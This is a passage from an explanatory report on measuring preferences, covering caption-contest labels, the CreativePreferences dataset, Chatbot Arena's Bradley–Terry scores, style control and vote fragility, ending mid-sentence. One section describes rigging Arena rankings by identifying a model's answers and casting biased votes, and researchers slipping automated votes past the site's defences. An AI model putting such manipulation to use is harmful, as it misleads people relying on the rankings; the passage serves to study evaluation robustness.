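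Moving the ranks closer together makes the labels less certain. On the same rough assumption, captions at ranks 35 and 305 would average about 1.53 and 1.42, though the real gap is probably wider because the top captions are rated higher than a bell curve predicts. With several hundred ratings each, most of these labels should still be right. But a label comparing rank 35 with rank 36 would be close to random, so a wrong answer wouldn't show a flaw in the model. A preference benchmark needs more ratings to stay reliable as the gaps shrink, whereas a mathematics benchmark can use harder problems without making its answer key less reliable.

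Kazemi and colleagues avoided this problem by adding more captions to each question instead of narrowing the gap between them. They wanted tasks that their two reference models would get wrong at least 30% of the time, and they noted that GPT-4 Turbo was right on about 70% of caption pairs. Their version gives the model a written description of the cartoon, one top-ten caption and the captions ranked 1,000 to 1,009. That makes eleven options, although they report a guessing rate of 10%, which implies ten.

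Among the models tested in early 2025, GPT-4o scored highest at 23.0%, ahead of DeepSeek R1 at 20.0%, OpenAI's o3-mini at 16.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 11.0%. Several generations of models have appeared since, so these scores are a historical baseline. The task has 200 questions, which gives each score a margin of error of about five or six points, so GPT-4o's lead over DeepSeek R1 could be due to chance.

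A fall from 70% to 23% looks like a collapse, but most of it comes from the number of options. Suppose a model's impression of each caption is the caption's true quality plus bell-curve noise. If the model is right on 70% of pairs, the better caption's quality must be ahead by

*d* = √2 × 0.524 = 0.74

standard deviations of the noise, where 0.524 is the point on a standard bell curve with 70% of the area below it. With nine wrong answers of equal quality, the model picks the right one only if its impression of that caption beats all nine others:

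P = ∫ φ(*x* − *d*) Φ(*x*)⁹ d*x* ≈ 0.26,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the share of it below a point. The same ability that gives 70% on pairs gives about 26% with ten options, close to GPT-4o's score. To reach 50% with ten options, a model would need to be right on about 85% of pairs.

Still, guessing scores much lower in the longer format, so the same number of questions allows a wider gap between the scores of a poor model and a good one. But both formats require the same judgement, and a reader who sees only the 23% could easily think that the captions had become harder to tell apart.

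Across their tasks, Kazemi and colleagues found that models trained to reason step by step gained most on formal problems and least on humour, sarcasm and common sense. For example, o3-mini scored 90.0% and GPT-4o 6.5% on a task that involves counting objects in a long list, but on captions o3-mini scored seven points lower than GPT-4o.

### Can editors check the crowd?

The editors' finalists seem to be a good check on the readers' ratings. If editors and readers choose the same captions, that would be some evidence that both are responding to funniness.

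The check would only work if the editors chose independently of the readers' ratings, and in the recent contests they did not. According to Zhang and colleagues, staff filter the entries before readers rate them, then use the ratings to make the final choice. If the editors drew three finalists at random from the readers' top 50, each finalist would still outrank more than 99% of the other entries on average. A researcher would find almost perfect agreement between editors and crowd, even though the editors had contributed no judgement. Readers also never rate the captions that staff rejected in the first filter, so the staff's taste shapes both sets of preferences.

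In the earlier form of the contest that Radev and colleagues describe, the editors chose before readers voted, so no public ranking influenced their choices. However, the data from the first 507 contests contain no ratings of the full set of entries, so we can't compare the editors' choices with such ratings.

Editors' choices can still serve as labels in their own right, as long as nobody treats them as a measure of funniness. Hessel and colleagues say that their editorial labels are not ground truth for funniness. Later work has not always repeated this warning. *Anamnesis* (2026), which presents a system for simulating survey respondents and tests it on the quality-ranking task, wrongly describes the labels as showing which caption won the contest. The right answer can be any of the three finalists, two of which lost, or a crowd favourite that was never a finalist.

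Spangher and colleagues take a stricter line in the part of their dataset that covers captions. A rule of their project forbids treating crowd ratings of humour as ground truth, so they use the editors' choice as the main label and keep a separate label for the crowd's preference. For each of 227 contests, they set the three finalists against two groups of wrong answers:

- the 20 captions with the highest crowd ratings that the editors passed over
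- up to 60 other entries chosen at random.

The main comparison uses the 20 popular captions. Finalists differ from random entries in length and topic as well as quality, so telling them apart is too easy.

This design avoids much of the dependence on the crowd. Since readers liked both captions, a model can't succeed just by predicting popularity, and the label records which one the editors chose. But the editors may have chosen for reasons other than funniness. They might pass over the readers' favourite because it resembles another finalist or an old cartoon, and that caption then becomes the wrong answer. A low score on these questions is therefore weak evidence about a model's sense of humour.

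Punctuation in the caption data also helped give away which captions were finalists. The finalists came from the magazine's website and had curly quotation marks, while the other entries had straight ones or none. A simple classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, scoring 0.996, where 0.5 is guessing. Standardising the quotation marks and dashes lowered the score to 0.730.

Spangher and colleagues then found 24 kinds of character, including hashtags and emoji, that appeared only in captions the editors had not chosen. Finalists were also more likely to end in a full stop (about 85%, compared with 69% of the other captions) and less likely to end in an exclamation mark (1.6%, compared with 12%). After the researchers removed these differences, a model that counted words scored 0.546 at telling finalists from popular captions.

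Similar traces may have helped Hessel and colleagues' caption-only model. The researchers matched captions on amount of punctuation, which would not have hidden a difference between curly and straight quotation marks. The 0.546 doesn't settle whether such traces helped, because it comes from a much simpler model tested with harder wrong answers.

Editors may also respond to things that aren't in the text. Spangher and colleagues compared the scripts of 36 sketches that aired on *Saturday Night Live* with those of 36 that the producers cut after dress rehearsal. None of their methods could tell the two groups apart much better than chance. With only 72 sketches, the study could have missed a modest difference, but the result makes sense if the producers were reacting to performance and running time.

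### How much of a preference can be put into words

Spangher and colleagues exclude captions from their main results because their models process only text, not the cartoons. The full dataset, *CreativePreferences*, has 42 prediction tasks in coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. Most of its 317 million judgements are vote and engagement totals, and about 16 million were recorded individually.

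Academic papers have all three of the dataset's types of label.

| Label type | Label for academic papers | Share captured by stated criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper verdict | Accepted by a conference | 61% |
| Expert curation | Won a prize | 64% |
| Community votes | Often cited | 58% |

The last column comes from a comparison of three ways of predicting each label.

- *Programs* compute features of a text, such as its length or whether its code passes tests.
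- *Programs and written criteria* add judgements that can be stated in words, such as whether a story reads aloud without stumbles. A language model scores every text on each criterion.
- *The full model* is a language model trained directly on the texts and their labels, with the criterion scores as extra information.

Spangher and colleagues measure each predictor by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other one. The share captured by stated criteria is then

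share = (AUC of programs and criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5).

For upvotes on short stories from r/WritingPrompts, the criteria reach 0.665 and the full model reaches 0.792. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the criteria account for 57% of the full model's gain (0.165 / 0.292). The full model learned the other 43% from examples, and no criterion on the list expressed it.

Overall, stated criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review, although individual tasks varied more. Humour was easier to put into words than the researchers had expected. Criteria such as whether the punchline sets up and then overturns an expectation captured about 85% of the predictable preference in joke upvotes. Programs did badly on humour, so a joke's appeal seems hard to compute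 even when people can describe it.

Of the label types, stated criteria explained expert curation best and community votes worst. The criteria also tended to miss more when more people were involved in each decision, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. Spangher and colleagues connect this with the idea that large groups develop unwritten shared norms. A crowd's votes may also depend more on things unrelated to quality, which a full model can learn but a list of sensible criteria leaves out.

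Neither a shortage of criteria nor errors by the language-model judge seems to explain the full model's advantage over the criteria. Adding criteria to the story task brought rapidly diminishing returns, with an estimated ceiling of 0.668. A perfect judge would raise the criteria's AUC by an estimated 0.031 at most on any task. When the two predictors disagreed about which paper in a group was highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria.

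A label can have a high share either because the criteria predict it well or because nothing does. If the criteria scored 0.54 and the full model 0.55, the share would be 80%, even though both predict poorly. Curated labels are often the least predictable of the three types, but Spangher and colleagues found almost no relation between predictability and the share across all their tasks.

The term "programs" is also used loosely. Of the 940 program features, only 17 run an actual check, all of them software tests. Another 918 measure surface properties such as length and layout. Outside coding, the program score therefore mostly shows how well a text can be judged by its surface properties.

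### Predicting votes without reading

Some labels can be predicted from information unrelated to the text. For links posted on Reddit, Spangher and colleagues tried to predict votes from the hour, the weekday, the post's age, the forum, the website it linked to and how often its author posted. These details alone gave an AUC of 0.844, higher than the full model's AUC for short stories, even though that model used the complete text. The researchers then selected a balanced set of links on which the same details gave an AUC of 0.508.

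Length was the easiest problem to fix. Popular stories on r/WritingPrompts were 1.3 times as long as unpopular ones, and sampling equal numbers from each length band almost removed the difference.

**Topic and venue** are harder to separate from quality. If horror prompts attract both more upvotes and more first-person stories, a model will learn to favour first-person narration. In flash fiction, the name of the magazine that published a story predicted whether an editor would put it on an annual best-of list, with an AUC of 0.793. A model that counted words scored 0.721 across magazines but only 0.537 within a single magazine, so it had mostly relied on words that identified the venue. Better magazines may well publish better stories, but a model can learn which magazines' stories get selected without learning to judge a story.

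The way researchers collect data can make a label correlate with time. One task compares posts that Reddit moderators removed with posts they kept. The removed posts covered eleven months, while the first sample of kept posts from most forums covered less than a week. Models could therefore use news events mentioned in a post to estimate its date and predict whether moderators had removed it. When the researchers spread the kept posts over the full eleven months, the full model's AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.03.

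Some clues to a post's score appear only after people have voted. People who write popular posts add notes thanking readers for awards, so Spangher and colleagues deleted these notes from the jokes. Many low-scoring entries among the stories were actually a standard notice from moderators that a submission had been removed.

Visibility is probably the hardest problem to fix, because votes affect who sees an item and therefore later votes. Spangher and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged the same works differently depending on what they knew about others' choices. They compare tweets only with others from the same news outlet on the same day, which removes some of the difference in audience, but they don't control for how many followers the outlet had. On a question-and-answer site, readers still see the highest-voted answers first.

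The researchers dealt with known confounds by comparing similar items, deleting telltale text or subtracting the part of a model's score that the confound could predict. For jokes, they grouped posts by length, format and topic, then compared the top quarter of each group with the bottom quarter. On the story task, adjusting for 70 suspected confounds lowered the full model's AUC from 0.79 to about 0.74, which removed about a sixth of its advantage over guessing.

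Each correction also changes what the label measures. If some jokes are funnier because they are short, comparing only jokes of equal length removes part of what made readers laugh. The adjusted label records which joke readers preferred among jokes of the same length, format and topic. It tests the writing more fairly but is worse at predicting which joke will do well on the forum.

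## From pairwise votes to a ranking of models

A benchmark can reuse its caption labels for each new model, but a ranking of chatbots needs new votes. The best-known such ranking comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that Chiang and colleagues opened in April 2023. It later became LMArena, and a company now runs it as Arena.

### How Arena collects votes

The procedure has changed little since the original paper, judging by Arena's *FAQ*:

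1. A visitor types a prompt of their own.
2. Two models answer side by side, without names.
3. The visitor can continue the conversation, then presses one of four buttons: the left answer is better, the right answer is better, it's a tie, or both are bad.
4. The site reveals the models' names and draws a new pair.

A vote counts towards the ranking only if the voter casts it before seeing the models' names. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise comparisons over scores because they saw no practical way to hold so many people to one grading standard.

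Arena doesn't pay its voters. LMArena argued that this makes the votes better because people vote on questions they care about, but it also means that the voters are self-selected. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, 77% of them in English-language conversations. Chiang and colleagues expected most of these users to be AI hobbyists and researchers.

Some votes now come from people who weren't looking for a comparison. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two models, and since May these votes have counted toward the ranking. The prompts in these battles are longer and harder. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in them favoured the answer on the left and favoured models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. Arena estimates both biases and subtracts them when it computes scores.

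Arena also discards some votes. It keeps only a limited number of battles for each very common prompt, which removes about 10% of votes, and it drops conversations in which the visitor tries to find out which model is answering. Since September 2025 it has also removed voters with statistically anomalous patterns. Identifying bad voters is difficult. Chiang and colleagues ran an early test on 25 users who typed repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 normal users. The stricter setting caught 13 of the bad users and wrongly flagged one normal user.

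Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard, and allows developers to test unreleased models privately. Since July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site has also offered a second kind of ranking that replaces new votes with judgments from reward models trained on millions of earlier votes.

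### From a win probability to a score

A model's raw share of wins depends on which opponents it met. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, allows for this. It gives each competitor a positive strength *s* and assumes that

P(A beats B) = *s*_A / (*s*_A + *s*_B).

If A is three times as strong as B, it wins 75% of their battles. Writing each strength as *s* = e^θ turns the ratio into a difference:

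P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B))).

Arena has to estimate the θs from votes. For each vote, let *y* be 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it lost, and let *p* be the probability that the formula gives for a win. The likelihood of the whole set of votes is the product of *p* for every win and 1 − *p* for every loss. Its logarithm is easier to handle:

log-likelihood = Σ [ *y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*) ].

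The fitted strengths are the ones that make this sum as large as possible. If θ_A rises slightly, each of A's battles changes the sum in proportion to A's result minus A's expected result. At the maximum these changes cancel out, so for every model

actual number of wins = expected number of wins.

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 battles, B beats C in 60 of 100, and there are no battles between A and C. The fit makes A 1.5 times as strong as B, and B 1.5 times as strong as C. A should therefore beat C at odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time.

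Only differences between θs affect the probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. Arena's scores stretch the differences onto a familiar scale:

score = 1000 + 400 × θ / ln 10,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.562, and 1 / 1.562 is 64%.

| Gap in points | Expected win rate of the higher model |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% |
| 25 | 53.6% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
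| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

The 400 comes from the Elo system for rating chess players, which Arena used at first. Elo adjusts a score after every game:

new score = old score + *K* × (result − expected result),

where *K* sets the size of the adjustment. Recent games count for more, so the same votes in a different order give different scores. That suits a chess player whose form changes, but a fixed version of a model has no form to lose. Arena switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023.

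The basic Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for ties, so Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026), which follows Arena's method, counts "both are bad" votes the same way, so its scores don't distinguish a tie between two excellent answers from one between two useless ones.

### Intervals around the scores

LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the public release of the code behind the leaderboard, includes an example based on about 140,000 votes from 2025. These were its top five models, all since overtaken:

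| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124 | 1118 to 1131 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1098 | 1082 to 1114 |
| Grok 4 | 1093 | 1078 to 1108 |
| o3 | 1079 | 1073 to 1086 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 1078 | 1071 to 1085 |

Arena used to compute such intervals by *bootstrapping*. It drew many random samples from the votes, refitted the scores to each sample and measured how much the scores varied. In July 2025 it adopted a formula that gives nearly the same answer with much less computing. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the estimated variance is 10.85, so the standard error is 3.29 points and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6.5 points, either way.

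The intervals determine the *rank spread* that Arena shows beside each rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose lower bound is above its upper bound. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper bound is above its lower bound. Grok 4 is third by score, but among the ten models in the example its spread runs from second to eighth.

It takes many votes to establish a small gap between two models. If two nearly equal models meet *n* times, the standard error of the gap is about 347/√*n* points, or 11 points at 1,000 votes. Confirming a five-point lead, which means the stronger model wins only 50.7% of the time, would take nearly 19,000 votes. The two models don't have to meet that often, because their battles against other models also help estimate the gap.

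Arena shows new and leading models more often than others. In the caption contest, this kind of adaptive sampling biases the means. Arena can correct for it by giving more weight to votes on rarely shown pairs, so that the scores estimate what would happen if every pair were shown equally often. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes tests in which researchers fitted several rating systems to some of the votes and checked them against the rest. Bradley–Terry could be accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, worked better with uneven numbers. Arena announced an improved weighting scheme the same month. Weighting can't add information about models with few votes, so it widened the published intervals.

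The confidence intervals account for random variation in which votes were collected from this pool of voters and prompts, but not for changes in who votes or what they ask. Narrow intervals also don't show that the Bradley–Terry formula fits the votes. Chiang and colleagues chose a method for computing the intervals that stays valid when the formula is wrong. In that case, the intervals are for the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores, which may still describe the votes poorly.

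### What one strength per model leaves out

Suppose model A writes short answers, B writes long and accurate ones, and C writes long ones with mistakes. Sixty per cent of voters want short answers and rank the models A, B, C. The other 40 per cent want detail and rank them B, C, A. Each pair gets 100 votes.

| Pair | Actual votes | Votes expected from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 to 40 | 42 to 58 |
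| A against C | 60 to 40 | 78 to 22 |
| B against C | 100 to 0 | 82 to 18 |

A beats both B and C by a clear majority. But A has 120 wins in total and B has 140, and the fit has to match those totals, so it puts B 53 points ahead of A and C 216 points behind A. B comes first because everyone prefers it to C. Removing C from the site would put A 70 points ahead of B, even with the same voter preferences and the same answers from both models.

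Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this happens in general. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the data, such as who the voter is or what they wanted. When hidden context varies and all pairs are equally common, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the options by *Borda count*, the average share of votes that each option wins against the others. Here the shares are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C. B's win isn't a mistake, because Borda count is a long-established voting rule and one of several defensible ways to combine the two groups' votes. However, visitors to a leaderboard can't tell that anyone chose this rule.

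Under Borda count, voters can also gain by voting insincerely. If half of the people who like short answers voted for C over B, B's share would fall to 55% and A would come first. Hiding the models' names makes this harder on Arena, but only if voters can't recognise a model by its answers.

Pairwise votes also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-application chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of satisfaction when the chatbot mentions the grant, and 20% gain 20 units because they can now afford college. Mentioning it raises average satisfaction by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units but loses the vote 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order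 of average satisfaction from comparisons alone, even with unlimited votes. The fitted ranking does match that order when people's deviations from the average follow the same random distribution for every option. This is plausible if the deviations come from lapses of attention, but much less so if they come from differences between rich and poor students.

A fit that gives each model a single score cannot show cycles in the votes. Suppose three equal groups of voters rank the models A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Each model has the same number of wins, so all three get the same score, and the fit predicts even odds for every pair.

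Differences between prompts can be as large as differences between voters. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B, an open model, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using a stronger version of GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python and 53.3% on recommending films. These win rates correspond to gaps of about 585 and 23 Arena points. An even mixture of the two topics would give a gap of 191, far from the gap for either topic. The figures are rough because each topic had only 30 prompts, and no person voted, but the contrast is too large to be luck. Arena now publishes separate rankings for eight occupational fields and for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total. These rankings help users who know which field matters to them, but each is based on fewer votes.

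The fit also hides changes in how satisfied voters are. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analyses 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The share increased among both newcomers and voters who stayed on the site. In 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. This is good evidence that comparisons hold steady while people's standards rise. Scores can still drift a little, because each "both are bad" vote counts as a draw. If a model wins 70% of decisive votes and there are no ordinary ties, the rise from 15.5% to 23.3% shrinks its lead from 122 points to 110.

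### Adjusting for length and formatting

In August 2024 LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced *style control*. LMSYS, the research group that ran Arena at the time, added terms for the answers' appearance to the Bradley–Terry formula. In the notation that Huang, Wang and colleagues use,

P(A beats B) = σ( ln 10 × (*r*_A − *r*_B) + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄ ),

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) and *r* is a model's strength in units of 400 points. The four *z*s cover length in tokens and the numbers of list items, headers and bold passages. Each starts as a proportional difference,

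(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B),

which is then divided by its standard deviation across all battles. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens and for almost nothing between answers of 500 and 520. The fit estimates the γs together with the strengths.

*RSI Arena* provides new estimates from an experiment in autumn 2026, in which ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model. People, some of them at a conference on language models, compared the chatbots on a site that copied Arena's procedure. The agents retrained their chatbots after the first round of voting, and people then voted in a second round.

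| Feature | Arena, 2024 | *RSI Arena*, first round (95% interval) | *RSI Arena*, second round (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

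A coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gets a boost of 43 rating points, which raises its chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50% to 56%. In the second round of *RSI Arena*, the boost for length was 68 points.

The new estimates are based on only 795 and 1,096 votes, so much of the variation between columns could be chance. Long answers also tend to have more lists and headings, which makes the effects of these features hard to separate. When LMSYS left length out of its own calculation, the coefficient for bold text rose from 0.019 to 0.056. The first column is therefore not enough to establish a lasting fact about human taste.

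In 2024, style control lowered Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The adjusted ranking has been Arena's default since May 2025. In August 2025, Arena made an exception for answers based on web searches after noticing that style had different effects there.

In *RSI Arena* the adjustment removed the leader's advantage. Before the adjustment, a chatbot that NVIDIA had trained from the same base model came first in the second round, 93 points ahead of the third-placed chatbot, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had trained (1,134 to 1,041). After it, NVIDIA's chatbot trailed that rival by 7 points (1,054 to 1,061). The organisers then ran extra battles between the leaders. NVIDIA's chatbot won 39 of 65 against the same rival and lost 18. Counting the other eight as draws, it took 66% of the votes, close to the 63% that a 93-point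 lead implies. Some of these votes also went into the ratings, so the two figures aren't independent. Still, when answers look different, as these did, the unadjusted score is the one that predicts which people will choose. The adjusted score estimates which they would choose if the answers looked alike.

### Is length a bias or part of the quality?

A list can make instructions easier to follow, and an answer that explains its reasoning is longer and more useful than one that doesn't. If voters prefer such answers for good reason, subtracting the effect of length also removes credit for quality. Suppose a model's answers are typically one standard deviation longer than its rival's, and it wins 60% of the votes, a lead of 70 points. With the 2024 coefficient, style control attributes 43 of those points to length and leaves 27. This adjustment is correct if the extra text is padding, but it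 penalises the better model if the extra text is a step that the other model skipped.

LMSYS concedes that its analysis is observational and that worked reasoning, for example, could both improve an answer and lengthen it. Arena gives the same warning about a later version, which also adjusts for emoji and for how positive an answer sounds, as LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* explains.

Style control gives each model its own strength in the formula, so it doesn't simply compare wordy models with terse ones. The coefficient for length comes mostly from variation within a pair of models. If A beats B more often on the prompts where A's answer is unusually long, the extra wins are counted as an effect of length. A model that is better and wordier on every prompt can therefore keep much of its lead. But the adjustment can still discount real quality, since A's longer answers may be the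 ones that contained more useful content.

People sometimes cite results from an automatic benchmark to support style control. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates which answer an LLM judge would prefer if both had the same length. This correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena had no style control yet, so its ranking reflected people's raw votes. The result suggests that length influenced the LLM judge more than it influenced people, but it can't show that people were wrong to consider length at all.

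*RSI Arena* offers some evidence on the other side. The longer answer won 72% of its first-round votes, but the chatbot that came last had a median answer length of only 61 tokens, and it stayed last even after style control raised its score by 91 points. The adjustment may have been too weak for answers this short, though it seems at least as likely that many of them were incomplete.

An experiment that shows voters the same content at different lengths would be the clean way to settle this, and LMSYS listed randomised trials among its plans. Until someone runs them on a large scale, it is safer to publish both rankings and be somewhat cautious about a model that leads only one of them. Arena's correction for position is easier to defend, because an answer doesn't become more useful by appearing on the left. Correcting for loading time, as Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* does in a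 rival leaderboard, is probably justified too, at least when the aim is to rank the answers and not the service.

### Removing two votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes they could delete to change which model ranks first. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models' scores, removed the votes with the largest effect, and refitted the scores exactly. In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, deleting two (0.003%) was enough to change the top model.

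Both votes were upsets in which GPT-4-1106-preview lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing them moved it from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. Upsets have the most influence because a vote changes a score in proportion to how unexpected the result is. For a model with 2,000 votes against typical opponents, deleting one loss in a battle it had a 90% chance of winning raises its score by about 0.4 points, and deleting two raises it by about 0.8. The top two models must therefore have had almost the same score for two votes to swap them.

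| Data | Judgements or games removed to change the leader | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena, human votes | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

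Deleting 17 well-chosen basketball games changes the top-ranked team, even though the result of each game is not in doubt. So a fragile first place is a sign of close competition, and it doesn't show that the votes are bad or measure the wrong thing. The deletions are also a worst case, since removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader.

A stable ranking isn't necessarily accurate either, because all the judges may share the same bias. The ranking from MT-bench, a set of 80 designed questions with expert judges, was the hardest to change by deleting votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that the experts and the careful questions made the difference. That may be so, but MT-bench also covers only six models, which leaves fewer close rivals. The study does show that being "the top model on Arena" can mean very little. Basing the ranking on intervals helps, but not completely,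 because in some arenas the leader still lost its undisputed first place when a small share of votes was deleted.

### Careless and dishonest votes

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, changed votes instead of deleting them. They took about 55,000 public Arena votes on 64 models and treated the resulting ranking as correct. They then replaced a share of the votes with random ones, as if some visitors had clicked without reading, and tracked three models.

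| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three moved by five places. Nobody knows whether 10% is realistic, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

When 10% of votes are random, expected win rates move towards 50%. A win rate of 64% becomes 0.9 × 64% + 0.1 × 50% = 62.6%, and a 100-point gap shrinks to about 89. By itself, this narrows the gaps between models but does little to change their order. Models change places mainly through luck, which is why one of the two models rose and the other fell, and they move many places only where scores are close together. The experiment is therefore a good reason to ignore a difference of five places in the middle of the table. It is less informative about large gaps, and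 it doesn't test whether careful voters reward the right qualities.

Dishonest votes do more damage because they all push the ranking the same way. When Zhao and colleagues gave 10% of the votes to one of the three models, it rose at least four places in every case. A cheat would first have to recognise the model's answers. Software with access to the model's internal word probabilities recognised at least 91% of them, but it also wrongly attributed 10% to 13% of other models' answers to that model. In October 2024 the team also got 100 automated votes past the live site's defences, making them all ties to avoid distorting the ranking.

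Filtering out voters who often disagree with others would discard honest opinions along with random clicks. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer-science students to judge answers to open-ended questions on qualities such as organisation and reasoning. Even with clear guidelines and as much time as they liked, the students agreed little better than chance on most of these qualities.

Careless voters can also favour one side without intending to cheat. Suppose 10% of visitors always pick the longer answer without reading either, and everyone else finds two models equally good. The model with longer answers then wins 0.9 × 50% + 10% = 55% of the votes and leads by 35 points.

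## Crowds and experts judging the same work

One answer to careless voting is to hire experts. They cost more and are harder to find, so it matters whether they would choose differently and whether that would change which model ranks first. The most useful evidence comes from studies in which experts and non-experts judged the same work.

### Chatbot answers judged by both groups

MultiPref is a public dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers from six chatbots. Two ordinary crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reduced each group's judgements of a pair to one verdict (A, B or tie) and compared the two groups' verdicts.

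The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, which left no majority expert verdict for those pairs. Jha's main analysis therefore keeps only the 2,885 pairs on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers agreed with each other. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, usually because one group saw a tie. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 pairs.

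This looks like a difference in taste, but chance could produce much of it. Suppose all four raters come from one group, never call a tie, and each pick the better-liked answer 82% of the time. Split them into two pairs and keep the items on which each pair agrees internally. The pairs would still name opposite winners on

2 × 0.82² × 0.18² / (0.82² + 0.18²)² ≈ 9%

of those items. Jha's second dataset points the same way. On 246 items from MT-bench, the benchmark's own authors and a set of recruited experts named opposite winners 8.5% of the time, although both groups knew the subject. The 9.2% is good evidence that a label depends on which people a company happened to hire. To find out how much of it comes from expertise, one would have to shuffle the four raters into random pairs and see how much less often those pairs conflict, and Jha reports no such test.

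### How tie-breaking changes the result

Suppose one expert prefers A, the other prefers B, and both crowd workers prefer B. If a split counts as a tie, the groups don't name opposite winners. If the rule is to record A whenever anyone in the group chose it, they do. Jha tried several rules:

| When two raters in a group differ | Opposite winners | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the pair out | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
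| Record a tie | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then B, then tie | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer B, then tie, then A | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then tie, then B | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

The first two rows describe the same 265 conflicts. Counting a split as a tie raises the total from 2,885 pairs to 10,461 but adds no conflicts, because a group names a winner only if its members agree.

The third rule gives a high figure because B wins 1.78 times as often as A in this dataset. Under this rule, one vote for A can cancel a vote for B in one group, while the other group often votes unanimously for B. Jha attributes the changed ranking in the last row to the same imbalance, because the mirror-image rule leaves the ranking unchanged. Still, a researcher who had tried only that row's rule would have reported that experts and crowds rank chatbots differently.

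### Six models and ten models

Experts and crowd workers ranked MultiPref's six models in the same order. Their disagreements on individual pairs mostly cancelled out in the averages. A model's win rate with the crowd was between 2.1 points lower and 2.8 points higher than with the experts, and these differences had a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

Two neighbouring models swap places if their shifts differ by more than the gap between them. Jha puts the standard deviation of that difference at 2.6 points, so

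P(swap) = Φ(−gap / 2.6).

The closest two models were 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping. To estimate what would happen in a longer ranking, Jha spread more models evenly over the same 20-point range. Treating each neighbouring pair as independent reproduces the published figures:

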